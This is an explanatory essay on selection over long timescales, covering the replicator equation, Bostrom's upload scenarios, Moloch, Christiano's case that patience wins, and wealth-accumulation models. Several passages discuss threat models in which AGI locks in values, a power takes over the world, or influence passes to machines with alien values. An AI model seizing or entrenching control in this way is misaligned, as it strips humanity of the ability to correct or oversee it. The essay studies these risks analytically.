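# Will competition hand the future to self-promoting entities, and can value lock-in be avoided?

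## How selection works and what value lock-in means

Over long enough periods, things that survive, grow and copy themselves accurately become more common than things that do not. Biologists use this principle to explain why living things are the way they are. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers also apply it to the far future of people, firms, states and machines, and of the values that guide them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) note in *AGI and Lock-in* that life could survive for millions of years on Earth, and plausibly for trillions in space. Over such periods, a growth advantage too small for anyone to notice in a century could determine who holds nearly everything.

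Self-promoting entities are people, groups, organisations or machines that pursue their own survival, growth or multiplication as an end and not only as a means. Three questions recur in the debate about them: whether long competition favours them, whether today's rivalries will last long enough for that to matter, and whether anyone can act for the interests of future beings without falling behind those who act only for their own expansion. People who fear the answers may want to stop the competition, but whoever stops it might also fix one set of values permanently.

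### Lewontin's three conditions

Selection is a change in a population's make-up that happens because some heritable variants survive, grow or copy themselves more than others. The best-known statement of when it happens comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
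- Differential fitness: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heritability: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

While all three hold, the population evolves.

Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, selection still occurs. Any entities that vary, reproduce and inherit may evolve, even if they are not organisms, which is why the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks could later apply the same conditions to AI systems. Lewontin complained, however, that biologists had accepted selection on units other than the individual with very little direct verification.

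One of his better-supported cases is a test-tube experiment in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let strands of RNA copy themselves in the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying. The original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If both started in equal numbers and had enough raw material, after an hour there would be more than 40,000 mutants for every original. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, and the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness depends on its environment, so a change of environment can remove its advantage.

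The three conditions are a rough summary. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith collects counterexamples to them and points out that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many offspring individuals have. Lewontin's later wording accordingly requires only that traits be heritable.

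Two of Godfrey-Smith's other cases bear on the long-term future, because organisations and machines may persist for ages without having anything like children. In one, nobody reproduces, but one type dies of disease faster than the other, so the mix of types changes. Godfrey-Smith is inclined to call this only a part of natural selection, but the change in the mix is what matters for who ends up with the future. In the other case, every individual splits into two, but one type takes a day and the other takes two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, yet after ten days one individual of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and one of the slow type has 32.

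Selection can also work with loose inheritance. Godfrey-Smith requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than random members of the population. Human values pass down in roughly this way. Writers on the long-term future use "fidelity" for how closely an agent's successors, copies or later selves share its values. A digital mind that could copy itself exactly would have far higher fidelity than any parent has had. These writers use "value drift" for unintended change in values over time or from one agent to its successors.

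### The replicator equation

To see how fast selection works, one needs growth rates over time. The usual tool is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, between 0 and 1, and dx/dt is the rate at which that share changes over time t. The group's growth rate per member is f, and f̄ ("f-bar") is the population's average growth rate, with each group weighted by its share. A group gains share if it grows faster than average and loses share if it grows more slowly. The growth may be biological or cultural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that "evolution" in such models often means a change in beliefs and norms, and *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) uses the equation for groups of people with different values.

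Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population and its growth rate is 0.1 per period higher than everyone else's. With only two groups, f − f̄ is 0.1 × (1 − x), and the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1 × x(1 − x). The ratio of the group to the rest, x/(1 − x), therefore grows exponentially at the rate 0.1. The ratio starts at 1/99 and has to reach 1 for the group to hold half, which takes ln 99 ÷ 0.1, or about 46 periods. The group's share rises slowly at first, taking about 17 periods to reach 5%, and reaches 99% by period 92.

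The time needed is inversely proportional to the advantage. With an advantage of 0.001 a year, the same group would take about 4,600 years to reach half. That is a long time for a state but very short compared with a million years.

The equation tracks shares, and a group's share can shrink while its numbers grow. If the majority in the example grows at 0.02 per period and the minority at 0.12, the majority is two and a half times its original size when it falls to half of the population. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways a kind of being can lose a competition. It can run out of resources and die out, or it can survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. Someone who cares mainly that good lives exist may be able to accept a dwindling share, but someone who cares what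 happens to most of the universe cannot.

An early lead also may not last, because the average growth rate rises as faster-growing groups spread. Crawford runs the model with three groups. The first starts at 98.8% of the population and grows at rate 1, the second starts at 1% and grows at 1.5, and the third starts at 0.2% and grows at 1.8. The second group's share rises to just over a fifth of the population, then falls as the third group overtakes it.

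All of these examples hold the growth rates constant, but real rates often depend on the mix of types present. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show that the equation then allows three outcomes for two types, leaving aside the case where neither has any advantage. One type may drive out the other, as above. The two may settle into a stable mixture. Or each may do better the more common it is, in which case the starting shares decide which one takes over.

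The Hawk-Dove game is a standard illustration of a stable mixture. Hawks fight over a resource until they win or get hurt, while doves retreat from any fight and share with other doves. If an injury does five times as much harm as the resource does good, hawks do better than doves while they make up less than a fifth of the population. Above a fifth, they meet each other too often and do worse than doves, so their share settles at a fifth.

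### Growing and wanting to grow

It is close to a truism that things which keep growing faster than others come to predominate. The disputed claim, that the things which predominate will value growth for its own sake, is much stronger. The replicator equation has no term for what a group wants, and Spiegelman's mutant RNA took over its test tube without wanting anything.

Humans are the obvious example of how selection can favour a behaviour without producing the matching motive. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and that few men do, because most people have no great desire for reproductive success as such. They want sex, and they enjoy raising children. In the past those desires produced plenty of descendants, but with contraception available they no longer do so reliably.

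Bostrom adds that if technology and society stayed as they are, human preferences would probably adapt. People might come to want descendants directly, they might develop an instinctive aversion to birth control, or a culture that celebrates large families might spread. Any of these would raise the birth rate, but only a direct desire for descendants would make people self-promoting in the strict sense. Strong selection for a behaviour therefore does not always determine the motive behind it.

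In a 2025 talk titled *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines two agents competing for resources, one to create happiness and the other to make paperclips. The two can behave identically while they gather resources and differ only in how they spend them. Carlsmith contrasts both with "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which an agent with any other use for the galaxy would hesitate to do.

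The dispute is about whether wanting growth for its own sake produces a higher f in the equation than wanting it for some further purpose. If the two motives produce exactly the same f, selection never favors either one, but a lasting difference of 0.001 is enough to have a clear effect within a few thousand years.

### Value lock-in and path dependence

Selection can keep reshaping a civilisation's values only while those values are still open to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as the point when a feature of the world goes from having a notably uncertain long-run outcome to a much less uncertain one, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors. These actors might end up adopting any of many different values before lock-in, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from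 a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it.

The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after seeing the histories of millions of civilisations like ours, while still being unable to predict such things as the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. By this standard, human extinction is a lock-in event. The definition also covers changes that are not permanent, such as value lock-in that ends when a civilisation meets aliens after a billion years, since it would have shaped most of what mattered until then.

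They considered and rejected a simpler definition, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's description in *The Precipice* (2020) of key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". That definition requires saying for whom change is impossible, which can be unclear. For example, if a government designed its officials to dislike certain reforms, they would never carry them out, even though nothing prevented them from doing so. Defining lock-in by how probable a change is avoids this problem. They admit the drawback that a ruler's rash decree can then count as lock-in, and so can the settled opinion of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

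William MacAskill, another philosopher, considers this the best definition he knows of but still finds the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a trap nobody can escape, whereas the central cases involve powerful people who could change course but won't. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work well either, because the long-run future can narrow without any single state of affairs lasting. For example, a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, or one country might come to dominate the world and then change its form of government many times.

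MacAskill therefore prefers the term persistent path dependence. Path dependence is a lasting effect of an event that could easily have gone otherwise. For his purposes, the effect must also last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change the expected value of the future. He is arguing against sceptics who think the effects of anything people do now, short of preventing extinction, will eventually disappear. To answer them, he only needs to show that some choices have permanent effects. His main reason for expecting such effects is artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can), which could preserve and enforce values indefinitely. On this view, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp threshold.

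### Two routes to fixed values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that talk of lock-in conflates two processes, which he describes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In the first, an immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent any deviation from its wishes. In the second, decentralised competition in a stable universe might continue until the fittest values have become the most common, after which it would change nothing further.

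Takeover and competition both end with fixed values, but they differ in what determines those values. After a takeover, the lasting values are those of whoever happened to win, so the outcome is path-dependent in MacAskill's sense. If competition runs its course, the same type may win whatever anyone does this century, because the environment favors it. A well-informed observer would then have known the result all along, and there might be no moment of lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition. But competition can also make the effects of an early accident permanent if each type does better the more common it is.

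Hanson distinguishes the two dangers because they call for opposite precautions. A central power strong enough to restrain competition between values could itself take over.

There are five competing views of how this will turn out. Bostrom warns that unchecked competition could gradually eliminate every kind of being people care about, and that the only remedy might be a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Paul Christiano, whose argument Crawford set out to criticise, expects influence to pass to whoever cares most about the long run, whatever they want from it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI will make it feasible to hold a chosen set of values steady for millions of years or more, which could end competition between values. Hanson doubts that any power will keep its values stable for that long, and expects even a ruler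 of the whole Earth to face alien competitors in about a billion years. Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), argues that competition produced human kindness and cooperation, and that it may produce something similar among many AI systems of roughly equal power.

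## The view that unchecked competition will eliminate what people value

### The Panglossian view

Bostrom wrote *The Future of Human Evolution* to undermine confidence in what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution, whether in genes, culture or technology, tends to make things better and will go on doing so. The view is tempting because life on Earth began with simple replicators and now includes creatures that feel, talk and reason, and because people have become much richer and longer-lived in the past few centuries.

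One of his objections is that the progress so far may have been luck. Suppose life goes extinct on 99.9% of the planets where it arises, before any observers evolve. All observers would still find themselves on the remaining 0.1%, looking back on a long record of success. They would see the same record if life almost always succeeded, so they can't use it to tell which of these universes they live in. This is an observation selection effect, because the evidence can be collected only where observers exist.

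The filter applies only to what had to happen for observers to exist. Observers could have existed without the rise in living standards over the last two hundred years, so that part of the record needs a different reply. One is Bostrom's other objection, that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the conditions that made evolution produce things we value may not last.

He thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that future conditions will reward the developments he describes, so he recommends agnosticism rather than predicting that things will go badly. His scenarios are meant to show that evolution could continue towards greater complexity and intelligence, without any sudden catastrophe, and still get rid of everything people care about.

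### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

In the first scenario, some people make many uploads, or working software copies, of their own minds. Neuroscience and AI then advance until engineers can isolate a single mental faculty, such as arithmetic or language, as a module and connect it to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. An upload that used to do its own accounts now rents an arithmetic module, and later it hires an executive module to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient than their rivals and lose ground to them.

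At the end of this process there may be no complete minds left. The economy might consist of single modules or huge colonies of modules, possibly none of them conscious. Bostrom points out that we already live among complex things, such as corporations, whose welfare we don't value for its own sake. Most people assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its members feel, and they will dissolve one that is no longer useful. A world of only such things could be rich and technologically advanced with nobody there to benefit. Bostrom would not consider it a catastrophe if machines replaced biological humans, as long as the machines were conscious and their lives went well.

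This scenario depends on a guess that minds unlike ours would be more efficient. The most efficient bundle of abilities might instead be roughly a human mind, because a mathematics module may work well only with a language module built to fit it. Bostrom admits this possibility but sees no good reason to be confident of it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy modules at will or send large amounts of data from one head to another.

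In the second scenario the workers stay conscious, but their lives contain little of value. Humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting exist because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy the fittest way of life might be constant, repetitive drudgery that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Anyone who stopped to enjoy a conversation would fall behind. This scenario assumes only that enjoyment uses up more in time or resources than it brings in, so it doesn't depend on which machines are conscious.

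### Why prosperity might be temporary

Both scenarios seem far-fetched to people in rich countries, where competition has left plenty of room for leisure. Bostrom replies that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. The desires evolution gave us no longer maximise the number of our descendants, as his sperm bank example showed. Couples in developed countries have far fewer children than they could support.

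That matters for income because average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for two centuries. The economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that population growth would keep pushing wages back down. His prediction appears to have failed partly because people want few children and partly because human reproduction is slow. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to mature.

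Uploading would remove the biological limit on population growth. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and the copy is an adult from the start. Bostrom suggests that an upload population could double in days or less. Suppose it doubles only once a month, while the economy doubles every year, which is far faster than the world economy grows today. After a year, there are 4,096 uploads for each original and they share twice the output, so average income has fallen to 1/2,048 of its starting level.

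Uploads that copied themselves could soon outnumber the rest, even if most uploads had no wish to multiply. If one in a billion copied itself every month and its copies did the same, it and its copies would be as numerous as all the others after 30 months. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that at least a few people alive today would do this if they could.

Expansion into space doesn't solve the problem either. A civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light occupies a growing sphere. The sphere's surface grows with the square of its radius, so the civilisation gains new resources at a rate proportional to t², where t is the time since it set out, and its total resources grow with t³. An unchecked population grows exponentially, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of t. The table starts with a civilisation that already fills a sphere 100 light years in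 radius and keeps expanding at light speed. It assumes that equal volumes of space supply equal resources.

| Population doubles every | Time elapsed | Population | Total resources | Resources per mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 10 years | × 1,024 | × 1.33 | 1/769 of the start |
| Year | 20 years | × 1.05 million | × 1.73 | 1/607,000 of the start |
| Century | 500 years | × 32 | × 216 | 6.75 times the start |
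| Century | 1,000 years | × 1,024 | × 1,331 | 1.3 times the start |
| Century | 2,000 years | × 1.05 million | × 9,261 | 1/113 of the start |

If the population grows slowly, the first few centuries are a golden age, and people living then might well conclude that Malthus was wrong. Better technology postpones the decline but doesn't prevent it. If engineers learned to support a thousand times as many minds on the same resources, ten more doublings of the population would use up the gain.

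Income stops falling when uploads can barely afford to run, because they can no longer afford to copy themselves often. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt. But the argument is about average income, which can collapse while some people stay rich. If the law protects property and makes people support their own copies, a wealthy upload who never copies itself loses nothing when others copy themselves. Bostrom accepts that strict property rights might protect what such people already own. Those rights would not protect the unclaimed resources of space, which the fastest-expanding agents would reach first.

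### Evidence from human fertility

Selection for larger families could also end the disequilibrium without any new technology. Bostrom cites figures to show that culture and religion already affect reproductive fitness. Women among the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect opposed to birth control, had nine children on average. Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions, and non-religious women were below average. Women with a university education had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling.

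The Hutterite figure came from a study published in 1953 and was long out of date by 2004. According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, Hutterite women had more than ten births each until the middle of the twentieth century. The rate began to fall in the 1960s and reached 4.8 by 1990, because women married later and had fewer children and more members left. The Hutterite population is still growing, but slowly. There were 483 colonies in 2009 and 544 in 2024, an increase of about 0.8% a year.

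*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) is the most direct attempt to predict how selection will change birth rates. In countries that have already moved from large families to small ones, twin and family studies put the heritability of fertility, the share of the variation between people that comes from their genes, at about 0.2 to 0.4. Before that transition it was close to zero. One plausible reason is that once contraception lets people choose, inherited differences in how much they want children start to affect how many they have.

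The United Nations assumes that fertility in these countries fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replace that assumption with an equation that animal breeders use:

Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f)

Here f is the number of children per woman, Δf is its change over five years, h² is the heritability, and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation. The remaining term, θ, is the average size of the families that children come from. It is larger than f because big families contribute more children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average woman has two children, but the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children.

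Collins and Page set h² at 0.3 and g at 6, and assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts. Under that distribution θ is always f + 1, so fertility rises by 0.05 children per woman every five years, or 0.3 per generation, whatever its current level. In their model, European fertility reaches 2.46 children per woman by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 under the UN's method, and world population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

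*Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) reports that fertility has fallen to record lows across high-income countries. Under Collins and Page's model, it should already be rising without interruption in every country that has completed the transition. Collins and Page warn that new ways of living can keep suppressing births for as long as they keep appearing, but their model has no term for this. The upward pressure they describe may well exist, but so far other changes have been stronger.

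High fertility makes a group grow only if enough of its children stay. The size of each generation of women relative to the last is the number of daughters per woman multiplied by the fraction who stay and live as their mothers did. A group whose women average 2.8 children, or 1.4 daughters, shrinks if only 70% stay, since 1.4 × 0.7 is 0.98. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, in *Amish fertility in the United States*, find that Amish women have just over six children each, and Anabaptist World gives a retention rate of 85–90%. Each generation of Amish women should therefore be more than two and a half times as large as the last.

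*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) simulates populations of groups with different birth rates and different success at passing on their traditions. Groups that do well on both counts gain share until the total population grows again. In the paper's ten-generation simulation of the world, Muslims become the largest religious tradition. This forecast assumes that groups can maintain their birth rates and keep their children in the tradition for two centuries or more. The Hutterites' birth rate fell by half in about thirty years. At the speed in Collins and Page's model, selection would need some 17 generations to reverse that drop.

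Human culture has so far changed faster than selection could act on it. This is much weaker evidence about uploads, because their copies would exactly inherit any desire to make more copies.

### Play and art as signals

The disequilibrium can't fully explain human play, because our Pleistocene ancestors also did many things with no obvious practical use, when their desires suited their environment much better. Biologists explain a good deal of this behaviour as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can carry a large tail, so peahens can rely on the tail as a sign of health. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may have advertised human qualities in the same way. If advanced minds also need to prove their qualities to one another, such activities may continue.

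Bostrom can't rule this out, but he doubts it. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates. Uploads may also have better ways to prove claims about themselves. A bank considering a loan already prefers to see the applicant's accounts rather than an expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect an upload's mind directly would make most displays unnecessary. The auditor's report would still be hard to fake, but it would require far fewer resources from an honest applicant than a display would.

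Even if costly signals survive, they need not be worth having. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of wealth. Gang violence can be a costly signal too. Future signals might be as beautiful as a nightingale's song or as ugly as a toad's croak.

### Spending on what one values

Bostrom contrasts agents he calls eudaemonic, which stay conscious and keep some interests of their own, with fitness-maximisers, which put everything into surviving and multiplying. A eudaemonic agent spends part of its income on things it values for their own sake. Bostrom assumes this spending does nothing for its growth, so it grows more slowly. The fitness-maximisers' success would not show that they deserved to win. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think that a good outcome.

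Agents without such interests are a threat only if they reduce the total resources left for eudaemonic life. Unconscious robots that owned property, for example, might enlarge the economy so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more in total, despite holding a smaller share.

Bostrom doubts that a eudaemonic life would be secure if those who value it simply paid for it. An economist might think this would be enough without intervention, since people today divide their money between investment and enjoyment as they please, and no government taxes investment to protect holidays. Bostrom gives three reasons for his doubt. One is that the more productive side might use its power to rob the other, either openly or by getting favourable laws passed.

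Values might also drift. If one eudaemonic agent in a thousand turned into a fitness-maximiser each generation and none changed back, the eudaemonic share would fall to 37% of its original level after 1,000 generations and to less than 1% after 5,000, even if both kinds grew equally fast. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but they would not stop minds from changing as they learn, grow or acquire new abilities. Forbidding all such changes would prevent drift, but Bostrom considers a world frozen in that way undesirable in itself.

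His last reason is a free-rider problem. A million people may all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future. Each sees that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else. Eudaemonic life then disappears, although they would all have preferred a deal in which everyone paid.

He is less sure that open conflict would eliminate the eudaemonic agents. Unlike plants competing for the same ground, intelligent agents can form alliances, and a war need not pit eudaemonic agents against non-eudaemonic ones. Some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning coalition, and they would be safe if technology allowed its members to bind themselves permanently to their agreement.

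Selection could also act on whole societies. A country that taxed fitness-maximisers and subsidised eudaemonic life would be less productive than a rival that did neither, and would fall behind. Its leaders might foresee this and abandon the policy long before any rival overtook them. Bostrom therefore concludes that if his scenarios would happen by default, only a singleton could prevent them.

### Moloch and value erosion

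Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, expressed much less doubt about where competition leads. His essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) names any competition that nobody controls after a god who demanded child sacrifice. The discussion forum LessWrong defines the idea with a passage from the essay, in which a group of people compete for something and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up some other value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once everyone left has made it, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but all are worse off. The cycle repeats until they have nothing left to give up.

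The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen scenarios in the essay. In one, rats breed up to the limit of their food supply, and only those that do nothing but compete and consume survive. This is a small-scale version of Bostrom's Malthusian argument. Other scenarios require no breeding or dying. In one of these, a group of fishermen would all gain if everyone used a filter, but they cannot punish those who don't, so the arrangement fails. This is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. It can wear down values within a few years, even if the competitors stay the same.

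Alexander concludes that competition will grind down all human values unless someone installs a "Gardener" over the whole universe to protect them. Carlsmith, who quotes the passage, asks how uncompetitive goodness really is. The blog Nintil replies that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness could triumph if they were only 95% selfish. That may well be enough to save the fishermen, who need only a few people willing to sacrifice something for the group. It helps the rats less, because if the slightly kinder ones leave fewer descendants, the population will become more selfish over time.

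In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) calls the broader process "value erosion". He starts from the worry that companies or countries racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety, and observes that the same pressure applies to anything else people value that makes them less competitive. Global economic competition, he says, may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. He suggests that in the long run, competition could spread countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values, and he cites Bostrom's paper as an earlier discussion of the idea.

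In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that when one group gains such an advantage, the others may lose their resources to it, as the eudaemonic agents do in Bostrom's scenarios, or adopt its ways to keep up. In the second case, every group survives and may keep its name and territory, but none still lives by its original values.

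## The view that selection favours patience, whatever the patient care about

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents fall behind because they spend some of their income on things they value, while fitness-maximisers reinvest everything. But the eudaemonic agents don't have to spend that income now. The AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from this point in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). His median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present. He disagrees with the assumption, which he often hears, that society will slide towards cut-throat competition unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it.

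### Why evolution seems to favour selfishness

Christiano holds that people can get more of whatever they want for the future if they survive, acquire resources and defend themselves, so evolution does not favour self-interest as such. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist spent her time making people happy now, he would expand unchecked. She will therefore expand too, or join with others to stop him, and use her share for happy people later. Christiano later used the name "strategy-stealing assumption" for the general claim that agents with good values can copy any strategy that wins power for others.

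Living things do not behave like this, which Christiano attributes to poor planning and poor copying. Animals, including humans, rarely reason backwards from a distant goal. A squirrel with no urge to hoard nuts would never work out that it should, so the urge itself had to evolve. Similarly, human organisations that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand in pursuit of other goals without compromising their values.

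Selection can act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, and a plan for the next thousand years is not such a trait. Values are copied poorly because parents cannot choose their children's values, and a foundation can grow only by hiring people who bring their own, so its values drift over time towards those of the people available for hire.

Machines or organisations that planned well and passed on their values intact would have neither weakness. Christiano expects selection among them to favour patient agents, who give up using resources now to control more later. Patient investors accumulate wealth. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. Those who care what government looks like in a century will use their political influence for that and let others win today's disputes.

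A future controlled by the patient would not necessarily be good. Christiano is optimistic, but he is guessing at what people want once their near-term wishes no longer count. He says people tend to be public-spirited when they think about the far future, and mostly want their views to improve with reflection. Even those who care most about their own nation or family seldom want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for it. If people with different long-term wishes bargain successfully, he expects the result to be, by his own values, perhaps ten times worse than his ideal but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that he knows mainly the views of academics and intellectuals.

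In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why anyone should expect stable, far-sighted planners to arrive in time, have altruistic values and be able to compete with everything else. Christiano put the chance that people would manage the transition between 50% and 90%. He added that a competitor unable to reason about the future is weak in the long run, unless it achieves something irreversible such as killing everyone else. Dai replied that the stable planners humans know how to build may simply be less efficient than other designs. This objection is serious because a small, steady advantage is enough for a rival to displace the planners. If careful planning lowers their growth rate by even 0.001 a year, then under the replicator equation their share of the population falls from half to 1% in about 4,600 years.

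### A model of capital accumulation

Compound interest shows how a patient owner could come to hold most of the world's wealth. Suppose all wealth earns 5% a year. One owner starts with 1% of the world's wealth and reinvests everything, while the other owners consume 2% of their wealth each year. Her fortune grows by 5% a year and theirs by 3%, so the ratio of her wealth to theirs rises by a factor of 1.05/1.03 each year. The ratio starts at 1/99, so she owns half of all wealth after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05/1.03), or about 240 years, and 99% after about 480 years.

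In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), Christiano describes a general model of this kind. He tracks values rather than people, so one person's self-interest and charitable aims count as separate owners. Values best served by investing everything gain share until they control nearly all resources. The shares then stay fixed, perhaps until some owners stop being patient.

Christiano calls this model naive and empirically untenable. If it were right, extremely patient owners would already dominate the world economy, and the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago would have had large, predictable effects on the present. He thinks it fails mainly because people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation.

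Most income goes to workers, so an owner of 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world income. Workers can save too, and that may be enough to cancel the patient owner's advantage. If capital receives 30% of income and earns 5% a year, annual wages come to 11.7% of the value of all capital. If everyone else saved about 17% of their wages, their combined wealth would also grow by 5% a year, and the patient owner's share of wealth would never increase.

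Governments may also tax large fortunes, and owners die. An heir or manager rarely shares a founder's values exactly, so some of the fortune goes to other purposes at each succession. In the example, the patient owner's wealth grows by a factor of 1.78 relative to everyone else's over thirty years. That gain would disappear if each generation of successors diverted more than 44% of the fortune.

Christiano expects machine intelligence to remove most of these obstacles. When machines do the work, whoever owns 1% of them also receives 1% of the income from labour. Owners could make machines share their values and appoint one as a manager that never dies. He is less persuasive about redistribution. He suggests that machines may win political representation, which would give an owner with 1% of the machines a proportionate voice against it. But that depends on what rights people give machines.

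He also considers the objection that accidents and windfalls would change who owns what. If the world grows by 2% a year and disasters destroy 1% of everything, net growth is effectively 1% and the shares stay the same. If what some people lose goes to whoever is lucky enough to find it, a rich owner can employ a number of potential finders in proportion to their wealth. He concludes that it is plausible, but far from certain, that machine intelligence will lock in the distribution of influence for a very long time. He worries that much of the influence could pass to machines with alien values just before that happens.

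### Patience in economic theory

In 1928, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people differ in patience, the most patient will end up owning all the capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. Suppose patient households add to their savings whenever the return is above 3%, while impatient ones do so only above 5%. At 4%, the patient accumulate capital and the impatient run theirs down. As capital becomes more plentiful, its return falls to 3%, at which point the patient hold their savings steady. By then the impatient have only their wages, which Becker's model does not let them borrow against.

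In *On Ramsey equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) construct an exception to this result, an economy in which the most patient household runs out of capital infinitely many times. They also give a condition on how the economy produces goods that guarantees the result.

Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add to the model newcomers who start with no wealth and whom existing owners do not care about. Capital per head then stays constant only if owners keep adding to their holdings. The return on capital therefore has to stay above the rate at which the most patient people would just maintain their wealth, and it may stay high enough for less patient people to save as well. Public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy lets less patient people keep some wealth even where the most patient would otherwise own everything.

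The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied selection in financial markets since the early 1980s. In their models, markets move wealth from some ways of making decisions to others. They borrow the word "fitness" from biology, but they explain in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that nothing in their models corresponds to a gene. Their main theorem, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), concerns complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. People can also sell their future wages in these markets, so they can lose everything. Blume and Easley prove that only patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs determine who survives, meaning whose consumption does not shrink to nothing.

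For the simple case in which the same odds apply in every period, Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) gives each trader a survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to the next period relative to this one. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for a trader with correct beliefs and grows as the beliefs get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

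Patience and accuracy can therefore substitute for each other. Believing that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time lowers a person's index by 0.0204. Having a discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.98 lowers it by almost exactly as much, so a patient person with that false belief may do about as well as a less patient person with correct beliefs.

According to the theorem, a trader's payoff function, which describes how much they gain from each level of consumption, has no effect on their survival. This is close to Christiano's claim that only patience matters. But the theorem assumes that traders cannot rob each other, that their values never drift, and that the economy's total output never rises above some ceiling.

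Growth changes the result, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. Let δ be the annual rate at which someone discounts the future and g the growth rate of consumption. Let γ be the percentage by which the value they place on an extra unit of consumption falls when their consumption rises by 1%. To save enough to keep up with the economy's growth, they need a return of δ + γg, and whoever needs the lowest return gains a larger share of wealth. If consumption grows by 3% a year, a perfectly patient person (δ = 0) with a γ of 2 needs a return of 6%. Someone with a δ of 2% and a γ of 1 needs only 5%, so their share grows even though they are less patient.

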